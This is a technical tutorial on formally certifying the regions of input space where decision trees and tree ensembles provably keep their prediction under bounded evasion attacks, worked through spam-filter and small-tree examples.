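# Finding the regions of input space where a classifier's prediction provably cannot change

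## What it means for a classifier to be stable on a region

A classifier is a function that takes a description of an object and returns one label from a fixed list. A spam filter, for example, takes an email and returns either "spam" or "legitimate". Stability analysis finds the inputs whose label provably stays the same under any change an attacker can make within stated limits. The technique comes from software verification. Researchers have applied it to decision trees, tree ensembles and neural networks, mostly for security.

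The filter works on an email's features, which are numbers computed from the email: how many links it has, how long it is, and what share of its words come from a list of sales phrases. With d features, every email is a point in a d-dimensional space. A trained classifier assigns a label to every point in that space, including the great majority that are far from any training email. All the points with a given label make up that label's decision region, and the decision boundary is where the regions meet.

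In the simplest useful example, the filter uses one feature, the percentage of a message's words that come from the list of sales phrases. It labels a message legitimate if the percentage is 10 or less and spam if it is above 10, so the two decision regions are (−∞, 10] and (10, ∞). A spammer whose message is at 10.6 can add a paragraph of harmless chat to bring the percentage down to 9.8 and get through.

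This is an evasion attack, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines as a change to the input of a model that is already trained and in use. Spam filters were an early target. NIST reports that two groups of researchers showed in 2004 that such attacks work against the filters' linear classifiers. Real attackers can also use simple methods. NIST describes a case in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing webpages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, without optimisation.

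Proving anything about an attacker requires first specifying what the attacker can do. This specification, called the threat model, defines a perturbation set A(x) for each input x, which contains x and every altered version of x that the attacker can produce. If the spammer can move the percentage by at most 1 in either direction, A(x) is the interval [x − 1, x + 1]. With several features, the shape of the set depends on the attacker. If the attacker can move every feature by up to δ (an L∞ attacker), the set is a box, which is defined by one interval for each feature. If the attacker can change only a few features, but can change those to any value (an L0 attacker), the set is made up of lines or planes through x.

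### Stability and robustness

*Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro et al., 2022) defines a classifier g as *stable* at x if g(z) = g(x) for every z in A(x), and as *robust* at x if it is stable at x and g(x) is the correct label. The stable set is the set of inputs where g is stable, and it depends on both the classifier and the threat model.

A classifier can be stable without being useful. A spam filter that labels every message legitimate is stable at every point of the input space, because no edit can change its answer, but it lets all the spam through. Measuring robustness helps, because it requires predictions to be correct as well as stable. But if six in ten test messages are legitimate, this filter still scores 0.6 for robustness on that test set without using any features. Reports of stability or robustness should therefore include the accuracy and the mix of labels.

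In *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Ranzato and Zanella (2020) sort test inputs by whether the classifier's prediction is correct and whether it is stable. They use the term robustness for predictions that are correct and stable, fragility for correct but unstable ones, vulnerability for wrong but stable ones, and breakage for wrong and unstable ones. In the vulnerable case, a stability certificate proves that a wrong prediction will stay wrong throughout the region.

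"Robustness" can mean something different outside this literature. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), an overview of methods from the international standards bodies, defines it as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances. A system can be robust in that sense and still be unstable, which the definitions above rule out because they make stability at a point part of robustness there.

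### Shrinking the decision regions

"Stable" also has a second use, and confusing the two leads to false guarantees. Ranzato and Zanella call a classifier stable *on a neighbourhood* of x if it gives every point of the neighbourhood the label of x. In the later ISO/IEC standard, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), stability likewise concerns whether one decision holds for every input in a domain, and "what is the largest stable domain?" is given as a typical question. A constant prediction on a region does not make every point in it safe from attack, because altered versions of a point near the edge can lie outside the region.

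The link between the two ideas is that g is stable at x exactly when its prediction is constant on A(x). In other words, the whole perturbation set has to fit inside one decision region. Writing R_y for the decision region of label y, the stable set is

S = the union, over all labels y, of { x : A(x) ⊆ R_y }.

Each set in that union is a decision region shrunk inward by the perturbation set.

The spam filter shows how the regions shrink. A legitimate message, with x ≤ 10, can move up to x + 1 at most. It stays legitimate as long as x + 1 ≤ 10, so it is stable if x ≤ 9. A spam message, with x > 10, can move down to x − 1 at most. It stays spam only if x − 1 > 10, so it is stable if x > 11. The stable set is therefore (−∞, 9] together with (11, ∞), and the unstable points are those in (9, 11]. The point 9 is stable and 11 is not because the filter counts 10 as legitimate, so moving to 10 changes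 the label of a message at 11 but not of one at 9.

The same filter has different stable regions under different threat models. Spammers do not want to make a message look more like spam, so a threat model might allow them to lower the percentage by up to 1 but never raise it. Then A(x) is [x − 1, x], every legitimate message becomes stable, and only messages with percentages in (10, 11] remain unstable.

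Narrow regions lose the largest share of their points. Suppose a filter labels (10, 11.5] as spam and everything else as legitimate, and x can again change by up to 1 in either direction. A stable spam message would need both x > 11 and x ≤ 10.5, which is impossible, so no spam message is stable. In general, an interval (a, b] shrinks to (a + δ, b − δ], which is empty unless the original interval is wider than 2δ. A classifier with many thresholds close together can therefore be very accurate but have hardly any stable points.

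When A(x) is a ball of fixed radius, shrinking removes a strip along the decision boundary. Liu and Hansen (2025) use this version in *Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?*, where the ε-stable set contains the points more than ε from the nearest differently labelled point. (For the filter with ε = 1, this also excludes 9, because the inequality is strict.) Methods that infer stability from a classifier's score margin rely on the same notion of distance to the boundary.

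The strip is a poor guide for other attackers, though. Against an L0 attacker who can set one feature to any value, the one-feature filter has no stable points, no matter how far a message is from 10. The shrinking is determined by A(x), which need not be small or round.

### One input at a time, or the whole space at once

Most work on verifying classifiers has considered one input at a time. A verifier receives a single x, usually from a test set, and tries to prove that the prediction is constant on A(x). Ranzato and Zanella note that A(x) normally contains infinitely many points, and that even with features restricted to 0 and 1, the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with d. Thirty such features allow more than a billion inputs. Verifiers therefore reason about sets of inputs instead of running the classifier on each one.

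The result of such a check holds only for x. ISO/IEC's 2023 standard lists this as a drawback of what it calls local robustness properties, since the guarantee does not extend even to other samples in the same dataset. Calzavara and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a small two-feature tree and two nearly identical test sets of ten points each. The tree's accuracy is 0.9 on both, but its robustness is 0.7 on the first and 0.4 on the second, because more of the second set's points fall in the unstable strips. Someone who measured only the first set would think the tree much more robust than it is.

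Requiring stability at every point of the space is too strict. If a classifier uses a feature at all, its label changes at some threshold or surface, and any point from which an attacker can push that feature across is unstable. Calzavara and colleagues observe that stability everywhere essentially requires the classifier to ignore every feature the attacker can change, and a spam filter that did this would have very little information left to use.

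Calzavara and colleagues instead look for *where* the classifier is stable. Their data-independent analysis takes only the classifier and the threat model, with no test set, and returns a region of the input space. The analysis runs only once, and the same region serves for any number of test sets. To check a new email, we look up whether its point lies in the region. This computation is much harder, however, than checking stability on a given test set. In an ensemble of trees, each input ends up in one leaf of every tree, and they point out that the number of leaf combinations to examine grows exponentially with the number of trees. For all but small models, the exact stable set is impractical to compute, so the analysis has to approximate it.

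### Which way to err

An approximate analysis can make two kinds of error, and one is much worse for security. If it declares an unstable input stable, an attacker can change a prediction that was certified not to change. If it fails to recognise a stable input, the operator loses some coverage and perhaps sends a few more messages to a human reviewer.

An analysis is *sound* if every input it marks as stable is stable, and *complete* if it finds every stable input. A sound analysis returns an under-approximation of the stable set, which is a subset that may leave out some stable inputs. An over-approximation is guaranteed to contain every stable input but may also include unstable ones.

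The spam filter shows how a sound analysis can miss stable points. Suppose the filter is a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about single features that ends in a leaf with a label. The first question is whether x ≤ 10. For messages that satisfy this, the ​next question is whether x ≤ 5, but it is needless because both resulting leaves are labeled "legitimate". A simple analysis might treat each leaf as a separate constant region and shrink each one by 1. This reduces (−∞, 5] to (−∞, 4], (5, 10] to (6, 9], and the spam leaf to (11, ∞). Every point in these smaller intervals is stable, so the analysis is sound. It is not complete, because it omits the stable points in (4, 6], where an attacker can cross from one leaf to the other without changing the label.

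The simple analysis left (4, 6] and (9, 11] uncertified, and together these contain all of the true unstable set, (9, 11]. Subtracting an under-approximation of the stable set from the whole space always gives an over-approximation of the unstable set, and vice versa, so either one can be computed from the other. Calzavara and colleagues start by over-approximating the unstable set. Their soundness theorem for a single tree guarantees that every unstable input lies inside the region their procedure returns, and they subtract that region from the whole space to get the certified stable region.

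Searching for attacks errs in the opposite direction. Each attack found is an unstable point, so a search under-approximates the unstable set, and where it finds nothing, it may have missed an attack. NIST recounts that one team bypassed ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples, and that another circumvented thirteen defences with attacks designed for each. An analysis that returns the empty set is sound but useless, so the challenge is to make the certified region large while keeping it sound.

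### Where the idea came from

Soundness and completeness are terms from the verification of ordinary software. No tool can automatically decide, for every program, whether it is correct. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) explains that tools must therefore give up full automation, generality or completeness, while soundness is the one requirement all formal methods share.

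Abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the late 1970s, gives up completeness. An analyser might keep one interval for each variable at each line, wide enough to hold every value the variable could take there, instead of following the program through every possible run. If a program divides by a variable whose interval excludes 0, division by zero is impossible. If the interval includes 0, the analyser gives a warning, which may be a false alarm because the interval can include values the variable never takes. Urban and Miné cite Astrée, an analyser that checks aviation software of a few million lines this way with very few false alarms.

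After others had applied the method to neural networks, Ranzato and Zanella applied it to tree ensembles in 2020, in their tool Silva. Boxes suit trees well because a test such as "is feature i at most k?" splits a box into two smaller boxes with no loss of precision. Silva encloses the perturbation set of one input in a box, finds the leaves of each tree that the box can reach, and uses them to compute an interval for each label's total score. In their example, four labels have the score intervals [4, 6], [0, 2], [5, 7] and [1, 4]. The third label always scores at least 5, which rules out the second and fourth, but the first might still win. Because two labels remain possible, this step doesn't settle whether the input is stable; if only one remained, the input would be stable. The computed set is an over-approximation, meaning it includes every label the classifier can output on the perturbation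 set and possibly others, so a verdict of "stable" is safe.

The imprecision comes from combining trees, because the leaves where two trees give their highest scores for a label may have no input in common. *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021) describes how Silva can remove this imprecision by stacking the trees into one large tree, in which each leaf of one tree becomes the root of the next. The paper also applies Silva to fairness. If A(x) contains the people who are similar to x in the relevant respects, stability at x means that the classifier treats similar people alike, which is one definition of fairness.

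Silva works only if the attacker's options form a simple mathematical set, such as all points within some distance. A few months later, Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese (2020) removed that restriction in *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* by writing the attacker as a program and analysing it with the same theory. Both methods prove robustness only for particular inputs. VoTE, a checker by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, divides the whole input space of an ensemble into classes of equivalent inputs, but without accounting for an attacker.

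Calzavara and colleagues combined the two in the first version of *Beyond Robustness* in December 2021, and the journal version followed in 2022. They wanted to prove resilience, which is stricter than robustness because it also requires stability throughout a neighbourhood of the test input. A neighbourhood contains infinitely many points, so they could not prove resilience by checking inputs one by one and needed to find the stable region itself.

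## Mapping the unstable parts of a single decision tree

A single decision tree is the easiest classifier to analyse, because each of its leaves corresponds to a box. Calzavara and colleagues demonstrate their analysis on a tree with two features, x1 and x2, and two labels, +1 and −1. The root test is x1 ≤ 10. Inputs that pass it go on to the test x2 ≤ 5, and the rest go on to x2 ≤ 8. Passing the second test gives +1 and failing it gives −1, so there are four leaves:

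- A: x1 ≤ 10 and x2 ≤ 5, label +1
- B: x1 ≤ 10 and x2 > 5, label −1
- C: x1 > 10 and x2 ≤ 8, label +1
- D: x1 > 10 and x2 > 8, label −1

*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives a quick way to check one known input against a tree like this. The method starts with the whole space at the root and cuts one interval at each test, which gives the box for every leaf. It then measures the distance from the input to the box of each leaf with a different label. The shortest of these distances is the size of the smallest change that alters the prediction.

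The input (12, 7) is in C. To reach B, an attacker must lower x1 by 2, and to reach D, they must raise x2 by slightly more than 1. If no feature can change by more than 1, the tree is stable at this input. The tree is unstable at (8, 6), which is in B, because lowering x2 by 1 leads to A.

For a tree with n nodes and d features, this check takes time proportional to n × d. Chen and colleagues measured distance by the largest change to any one feature (L∞). *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* (2020) extends their method to the other standard distances with the same running time. The boxes don't depend on the input, so Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues compute them once and repeat only the distance step for each new input (*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, 2023).

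A data-independent analysis has to work out which leaves an attacker could reach from each part of the input space, covering all inputs at once, because it has no specific input to measure from.

### What the attacker can change, and at what price

In the 2022 threat model, the attacker has a budget b, and altering a feature uses a whole number of units of that budget, set separately for each feature. Each feature also has an interval of permitted changes. The attacker can alter any set of features that together use at most b units, adding to each one any amount from its interval. The size of the change doesn't affect how many units it uses. A feature that nobody can alter gets the interval [0, 0].

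Suppose a spam filter uses the percentage of sales words, the number of links and the age of the sender's account. The spammer can lower the percentage by up to one percentage point, which uses 1 unit of their budget, or remove up to three links, which uses 2 units, but cannot change the account's age. With a budget of 2 units they can make either change but not both, which would take 3 units.

The model covers the two attackers most common in this literature:

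- An L0 attacker who can change up to k features has the interval (−∞, ∞) and a price of 1 for every feature, and a budget of k.
- An L∞ attacker with a limit of δ has the interval [−δ, δ] and a price of 1 for every feature, and a budget of d.

Prices and budgets come from an earlier model by some of the same researchers. In *TREANT*, a paper on training trees to withstand evasion attacks, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019) argued that limits based on distance suit images but not many other problems. For instance, an attacker may be able to push a feature in only one direction, or not change it at all. The attacker in their model had a list of rules and could apply them repeatedly until the budget ran out. Each rule applied only if a feature's current value was in a certain range.

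The 2022 model is simpler because it drops the ranges and the repetition. As a result, it can't express a rule such as "a message with more than 20 links can lose five of them, but one with fewer links can lose only one". It also can't express a limit on Euclidean distance, where a large change to one feature reduces how much the others can change. Calzavara and colleagues leave both extensions to future work.

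### Symbolic attacks

A tree only compares features with thresholds, so a change that crosses no threshold cannot alter an input's path. The infinitely many possible attacks can therefore be grouped into a finite number of cases, which the paper calls *symbolic attacks*. A symbolic attack consists of a box of original inputs (the pre-image), a box of altered inputs (the post-image) and a cost. It represents inputs that an attacker moves from the pre-image into the post-image for at most that cost. If the cost is 0, the attacker has done nothing and the two boxes are the same.

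The analysis gives every node a list of symbolic attacks, which together describe all the ways an input can reach that node. The root has one symbolic attack, in which both boxes are the whole input space and the cost is 0. The analysis derives every other node's list from its parent's list.

Consider a node with the test x_f ≤ v, where the attacker can add any amount from L to H to feature f, with L negative and H positive. Each symbolic attack at this node can produce up to two at the left child:

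1. *The attacker pays nothing more.* Some inputs in the altered box may already satisfy x_f ≤ v. The analysis keeps these and cuts the altered interval for f at v. If the attacker has not touched f so far, it cuts the original interval at v as well. If the attacker has already changed f, it cuts the original interval at v − L instead, because an input above v − L could not have come down as far as v.
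2. *The attacker pays to cross the threshold.* This requires that f is so far untouched and that the budget still covers its price. The original interval for f shrinks to the part in (v, v − L], the altered interval shrinks to the part in (v + L, v], and the cost goes up by the price of f.

The right child works the same way in the other direction. An attacker who crosses v upward starts in (v − H, v] and ends in (v, v + H].

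In the example, the attacker can change one feature by up to 1, so both intervals are [−1, 1], and changing either feature uses 1 unit of a budget of 1. The left child of the root receives two symbolic attacks. One has x1 ≤ 10 in both boxes and uses none of the budget. In the other, the attacker moves x1 from (10, 11] into (9, 10]. This uses up the budget, so the attacker cannot also change x2.

If the tree then tested x1 again, say with x1 ≤ 9.5, the attacker's change to x1 would not be counted a second time. The analysis would narrow the altered interval to (9, 9.5] and the original one to (10, 10.5], because the attacker can't lower an x1 value above 10.5 to 9.5.

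These are the lists at the four leaves, with the interval for x1 first in each box:

| Leaf | Original box | Altered box | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (+1) | (−∞, 10] × (−∞, 5] | the same | 0 |
| A (+1) | (−∞, 10] × (5, 6] | (−∞, 10] × (4, 5] | 1 |
| A (+1) | (10, 11] × (−∞, 5] | (9, 10] × (−∞, 5] | 1 |
| B (−1) | (−∞, 10] × (5, ∞) | the same | 0 |
| B (−1) | (−∞, 10] × (4, 5] | (−∞, 10] × (5, 6] | 1 |
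| B (−1) | (10, 11] × (5, ∞) | (9, 10] × (5, ∞) | 1 |
| C (+1) | (10, ∞) × (−∞, 8] | the same | 0 |
| C (+1) | (10, ∞) × (8, 9] | (10, ∞) × (7, 8] | 1 |
| C (+1) | (9, 10] × (−∞, 8] | (10, 11] × (−∞, 8] | 1 |
| D (−1) | (10, ∞) × (8, ∞) | the same | 0 |
| D (−1) | (10, ∞) × (7, 8] | (10, ∞) × (8, 9] | 1 |
| D (−1) | (9, 10] × (8, ∞) | (10, 11] × (8, ∞) | 1 |

### Comparing the leaves

An input is unstable if an attacker can move it from its leaf to a leaf with a different label. A leaf's cost-0 entry describes the inputs that reach it without an attack, and its positive-cost entries describe the inputs that an attacker can move there. The analysis therefore intersects each leaf's cost-0 box with the original box of every positive-cost entry at every leaf with a different label, and adds each non-empty intersection to the list of possibly unstable regions.

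The example needs 16 such comparisons, and six of them give a non-empty box:

- from A to B: x1 ≤ 10 and x2 in (4, 5]
- from B to A: x1 ≤ 10 and x2 in (5, 6]
- from B to C: x1 in (9, 10] and x2 in (5, 8]
- from C to B: x1 in (10, 11] and x2 in (5, 8]
- from C to D: x1 > 10 and x2 in (7, 8]
- from D to C: x1 > 10 and x2 in (8, 9]

The six boxes join into three strips. On the left, where x1 ≤ 10, the tree is unstable for x2 in (4, 6]. On the right, where x1 > 10, it is unstable for x2 in (7, 9]. A vertical strip connects the two, with x1 in (9, 11] and x2 in (5, 8].

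The vertical strip stops at x2 = 5 and x2 = 8 because crossing the threshold at x1 = 10 changes the prediction only between those values. Below x2 = 5, the leaves on both sides give +1, and above x2 = 8 they both give −1. Shrinking each leaf separately, as in the simple analysis of the spam filter, would have discarded inputs along the whole line x1 = 10, including stable ones. Comparing only leaves with different labels keeps those stable inputs.

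We can measure the unstable set within the rectangle where x1 is in [0, 20] and x2 is in [0, 12], which has an area of 240. The strips have areas of 20, 20 and 6, and the vertical one overlaps each of the others in a unit square. The unstable set therefore has an area of 44, or about 18% of the rectangle.

Raising the budget to 2 lets the attacker change both features by up to 1, and the unstable area grows to 46. The increase comes from two unit squares, (9, 10] × (8, 9] and (10, 11] × (4, 5], where the attacker can change the prediction only by changing both features. For example, the tree gives −1 to (9.5, 8.5). Raising x1 by 1 leads to D, which is also −1, and lowering x2 by 1 stays in B. Doing both gives (10.5, 7.5), which is in C and gets +1.

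The same tree has a very different map under other attackers. An L0 attacker who can set any one feature to any value makes the whole space unstable, since a low enough x2 always gives +1 and a high enough x2 always gives −1. If the attacker can set x1 to any value but can't change x2, the unstable set is the strip with x2 in (5, 8], which covers 60 of the 240 units.

The last case also helps check fairness. *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2022) reuses the stability analysis with an imaginary attacker who can change only a sensitive feature, such as a person's sex. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) later estimates how many regions of an ensemble's input space are sensitive to chosen features.

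The analysis also returns an altered box with each unstable region, and this box can be too large. For the move from B to C, the altered box is (10, 11] × (4, 8], although an attacker who has used the whole budget on x1 can't bring x2 below 5. This doesn't affect the unstable set of a single tree, which depends only on the original boxes, but the extension to ensembles also uses the altered boxes.

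### Why the analysis misses no unstable input

If a tree assigns different labels to an input x and an altered version z in A(x), the soundness theorem for single trees guarantees that the analysis returns a symbolic attack with x in its original box and z in its altered box.

The proof first shows that the lists are sound at every node. Whenever the path of an altered input z passes through a node, that node's list must have a symbolic attack with x in the original box and z in the altered box. This clearly holds at the root, where both boxes are the whole space. The proof then goes down the tree. Suppose the claim holds at a node with the test x_f ≤ v, and that z goes left, so z_f ≤ v. There are three situations to consider:

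- If the symbolic attack has not touched f and x_f ≤ v, both x and z satisfy the test, and the first rule keeps them.
- If the symbolic attack has not touched f and x_f > v, the attacker must have lowered f across the threshold. Since they can lower it by at most |L|, x_f is in (v, v − L] and z_f is in (v + L, v]. The second rule creates exactly this case, and the budget covers it because z is in A(x).
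- If the symbolic attack has already changed f, the first rule cuts the original interval at v − L. This keeps x, because an attacker who got x_f down to v or below must have started no higher than v − L.

The same reasoning applies when z goes right, so the claim holds at every leaf.

Suppose x is unstable, and z is an altered version with a different label. The leaf that x reaches without an attack has a cost-0 entry whose original box contains x. The leaf that z reaches also has an entry whose original box contains x, but its cost is positive because x does not reach that leaf without an attack. The two leaves have different labels, so the analysis compares these entries. Both original boxes contain x, so x is in one of the regions the analysis returns.

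### Whether the regions contain false alarms

Soundness alone would allow the regions to include stable inputs. Calzavara and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that every symbolic attack their analysis returns contains at least one real attack. They consider the question of little practical value because people rarely use single trees and the analysis of ensembles is incomplete anyway. The conjecture is weaker than completeness, since a region with one unstable input could still contain many stable ones.

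For the L0 and L∞ attackers, however, there is a short argument that the regions are exact. Take any input x in the original box of a paid attack at some leaf. The features that the attack leaves alone already satisfy the leaf's tests. For a feature that the attack lowers, let q be the top of the altered interval. The two rules ensure that x_f is above q but no higher than q − L. Moving x_f down to q therefore takes a change between L and 0, which the attacker is allowed to make. The same holds in reverse for a feature that the attack raises. The permitted change to one feature doesn't depend on the changes to the others, so the attacker can make all of them at once and bring x to the leaf. Every input in a returned region is then unstable. (This assumes that the tree has no redundant tests, where earlier tests have already settled the answer.)

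The argument relies on each interval containing 0, which the threat model does not require. Suppose a spammer can insert a fixed block of text that raises a feature x by at least 2 and at most 3. A tree that uses only x labels messages spam up to 9, legitimate in (9, 10], spam in (10, 11] and legitimate above 11, and its root test is x ≤ 10. A message in (9, 10] that receives the block ends up in (11, 13], where it is still legitimate, so it is stable. The analysis nevertheless returns (9, 10] as unstable, because its rules use only the largest change the attacker can make and therefore treat (10, 11] as within reach. The returned region contains no real attack, so the conjecture fails for intervals like [2, 3].

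The experiments used only symmetric intervals, and the analysis showed no measurable loss of precision on them. Calzavara and colleagues trained 24 single trees of depth 3, 5 or 7 on four public datasets, half with a standard algorithm and half with TREANT. The attacker could change one feature. For each tree, the researchers computed the share of test inputs that could be proved robust using the stable region, and compared it with the true share from an exact method that checks inputs one at a time. The two shares agreed to three decimal places for all 24 trees. This tests the map only at the points in the test sets, but from the argument above we would expect the same agreement across the entire space.

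### Storing the result, and the time it takes

Writing out the certified stable region as a list of boxes can be impractical. As the fairness paper points out, subtracting one box from another can leave a number of pieces proportional to d, and each further subtraction can break up every piece again. With m unstable boxes, the number of pieces can grow as fast as d to the power m. Keeping the unstable boxes and checking that a new input is in none of them is much more efficient. For the example tree, this means checking at most six boxes.

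In the experiments, the analysis always computed the list in less than a second on trees of depth 3 to 15 trained with TREANT on the Diabetes dataset. The deepest of these trees may be smaller than their depth suggests. A full tree of depth 15 has 32,768 leaves, but Diabetes has only 768 records, and about 614 of them were used for training. If every leaf holds at least one training record, no tree can have more than about 614 leaves.

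The budget also affects the amount of work. Suppose a leaf lies below D tests, each on a different feature, and changing each feature uses 1 unit of the budget. With a budget of 1, the attacker can cross at most one threshold, so the leaf has up to D + 1 symbolic attacks, including the one that crosses none. If the budget covers every feature, the attacker can cross any combination of thresholds, which gives up to 2^D. In the example, these limits are three per leaf for the attacker who can change one feature and four for the attacker who can change both. At depth 15, they would be 16 and 32,768, so analyzing a large tree with a large budget could take far longer than analyzing the Diabetes trees did.

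## Extending the analysis to ensembles of trees

Several decision trees together usually predict better than one. In a random forest, each tree learns from a random part of the training data, and the forest predicts the label most of its trees vote for. Gradient-boosted ensembles instead add up numerical scores from their trees. Calzavara and colleagues implemented their ensemble analysis for majority voting between two labels.

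An ensemble can be stable at an input where some of its trees are not. In their 2023 paper on verifiable learning, Calzavara and colleagues illustrate this with three trees that each ask one question about the feature x1:

- Tree 1 votes +1 if x1 is above 10.
- Tree 2 votes +1 if x1 is at most 12.
- Tree 3 votes +1 if x1 is at most 17.

Otherwise, each tree votes −1. Suppose x1 is 11 and an attacker can change it by up to 2. The attacker can flip tree 1 by lowering x1 to 10 or less, or flip tree 2 by raising x1 above 12. They can't do both at once, so at least two trees always vote +1 and the ensemble is stable. Ensembles are hard to analyze because, besides finding where each tree is unstable, the analysis has to work out which votes an attacker can change together.

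### The threshold grid

A tree's vote can change only at one of its thresholds. If we draw the thresholds of all the trees across the input space, they cut it into a grid of boxes. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, call these boxes cells. All the inputs in a cell reach the same leaf in every tree, so the ensemble gives them all the same label. The three voting trees have four cells:

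| Cell | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x1 ≤ 10 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 10 < x1 ≤ 12 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 12 < x1 ≤ 17 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| x1 > 17 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The ensemble behaves like a single tree that tests whether x1 ≤ 17, and the thresholds at 10 and 12 have no effect on its label. An attacker who can change x1 by up to 2 can change the prediction only if x1 starts in (15, 19].

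Checking every cell works here, but the number of cells grows very quickly with the number of features. A feature with k different thresholds has k + 1 intervals, and a cell takes one interval from each feature, so

number of cells = (k₁ + 1) × (k₂ + 1) × … × (k_d + 1).

With 8 features and 20 thresholds on each, the thresholds divide the input space into 21^8, or about 38 billion, cells. A small forest can have these 160 thresholds, since 23 trees of depth 3 contain up to 161 splits. A ninth feature with 20 thresholds would multiply the number of cells by 21.

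Naik and colleagues use the same grid and encode each cell as a list of true-or-false answers, one per threshold. An input with x1 ≤ 10 must also have x1 ≤ 12, so 20 thresholds on one feature allow only 21 combinations of answers instead of 2^20.

An exact map of the stable set needs an even finer grid. If the attacker can change a feature by up to δ, they can move values between v − δ and v + δ across a threshold at v, so stability can change at those two endpoints as well as at v. In the example with 8 features, this gives up to 60 cuts per feature and up to 61^8 cells, or about 190 trillion.

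### Listing the classes of inputs that reach the same leaves

The grid is finer than necessary because each threshold cuts across the whole input space, even though its tree may use it only in part of that space. For example, the four-leaf tree analysed earlier has one threshold on x1 and two on x2, which makes six cells. Grouping inputs by the leaves they reach gives fewer, larger boxes.

*Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) uses this grouping in a tool called VoTE. The tool starts with a box that contains every input and follows one path down the first tree, cutting the box at each test. At the leaf, it takes what remains of the box to the root of the second tree, and so on through all the trees. If a cut leaves the box empty, no input can take that combination of paths, so VoTE abandons it and all its continuations. A box that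 is still nonempty at a leaf of the last tree is one complete class, and the leaves reached along the way determine its output. VoTE explores the smaller part of each cut box first to find contradictions early.

With B trees of depth d, there are up to 2^(d × B) combinations of leaves, so VoTE depends on most of them being contradictory. The three voting trees have eight combinations but only four classes. One of the missing combinations would require x1 to be both at most 10 and above 12.

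Contradictions arise only when different trees test the same features. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani trained ensembles to predict collisions between two vehicles from six features, and VoTE could list every class for boosted ensembles of 25 trees. On images of handwritten digits, which have 784 features (one per pixel), it could handle at most four trees of depth 10, and they stopped the run on five trees after 72 hours. With so many pixels available, the trees shared few features, so VoTE could rule out few combinations of leaves. Five full trees of depth 10 have 2^50 such combinations, more than a million billion.

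*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) points out that VoTE can check very general properties. However, VoTE does not account for an attacker, so someone with a full list of classes would still have to work out which classes an attacker can reach from each one.

Another exact method, from Vidal and colleagues, rewrites a forest as the smallest single tree that gives the same label to every input. We could then run the single-tree analysis on the result. For the three voting trees, the rewritten tree tests only whether x1 ≤ 17. For real forests, the single tree is usually larger than the original forest. On six datasets, forests of ten trees of depth 3 had an average of 51 leaves in total, while the equivalent trees of minimum depth had an average of 567. For the breast cancer data, the equivalent tree had 2,279 leaves.

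Vidal and colleagues reduced the average number of leaves to 33 by removing every split that had training data on only one side, with almost no effect on accuracy. But this pruning isn't safe for a stability proof, because the pruned tree can disagree with the forest wherever there is no training data, and an attacker may be able to move an input there.

*Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2021) describes a version of VoTE that lists classes only when necessary. It first computes bounds on the ensemble's output over a whole box. If the bounds are inconclusive, it picks one tree, cuts the box along that tree's leaves and tries again on each piece. In the worst case it cuts by every tree, which amounts to listing classes. Calzavara and colleagues criticised an earlier description of this version for lacking a soundness proof.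 In the 2021 paper, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani argue that the algorithm is sound and complete because the bounds are conservative and become exact once it has cut by every tree.

### Pooling the unstable regions of the single trees

The 2022 analysis also refines boxes only where necessary, but it starts from places where an attacker could change at least one vote. It runs the single-tree analysis on every tree and pools the resulting symbolic attacks as candidates. Each candidate describes a move that may change one tree's vote.

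The pool covers every unstable input. Suppose the ensemble gives different labels to an input x and an altered version z. At least one tree must then vote differently on x and z, since otherwise the majority would be the same. The soundness theorem for single trees guarantees that this tree's list has a candidate with x in its original box and z in its altered box, and the pool contains the whole list.

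The pool usually covers too much, though, because a changed vote need not change the majority. For the three voting trees, it has six candidates:

| Source | Original box | Altered box | Ensemble's labels | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree 1 | (8, 10] | (10, 12] | +1 and +1 | discard |
| Tree 1 | (10, 12] | (8, 10] | +1 and +1 | discard |
| Tree 2 | (10, 12] | (12, 14] | +1 and +1 | discard |
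| Tree 2 | (12, 14] | (10, 12] | +1 and +1 | discard |
| Tree 3 | (15, 17] | (17, 19] | +1 and −1 | keep |
| Tree 3 | (17, 19] | (15, 17] | −1 and +1 | keep |

The original boxes of the two remaining candidates make up (15, 19], which is the exact unstable set.

### Discarding, keeping and splitting candidates

To find the ensemble's label on a box, the algorithm sends the box down each tree. At a test x_f ≤ v, the box goes left if its interval for feature f lies entirely at or below v, right if the interval lies entirely above v, and both ways otherwise. The tree is decided on a label if every leaf the box reaches has that label, and undecided otherwise.

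The algorithm then counts the decided trees. If more than half of all the trees are decided on one label, the ensemble must give that label to every input in the box. Otherwise, the algorithm assumes that both labels are possible. This count is fast but imprecise. An exact answer can take a very long time to compute because, as Vidal and colleagues note, proving that a region has a single label is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

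The algorithm does this for both boxes of a candidate, with three possible results:

1. *Both boxes have the same single label.* Moving an input from one box to the other cannot change the prediction, so the algorithm discards the candidate.
2. *Each box has a single label, and the two labels differ.* Splitting the boxes further would not change this, so the algorithm sets the candidate aside as possibly unstable and does not examine it again.
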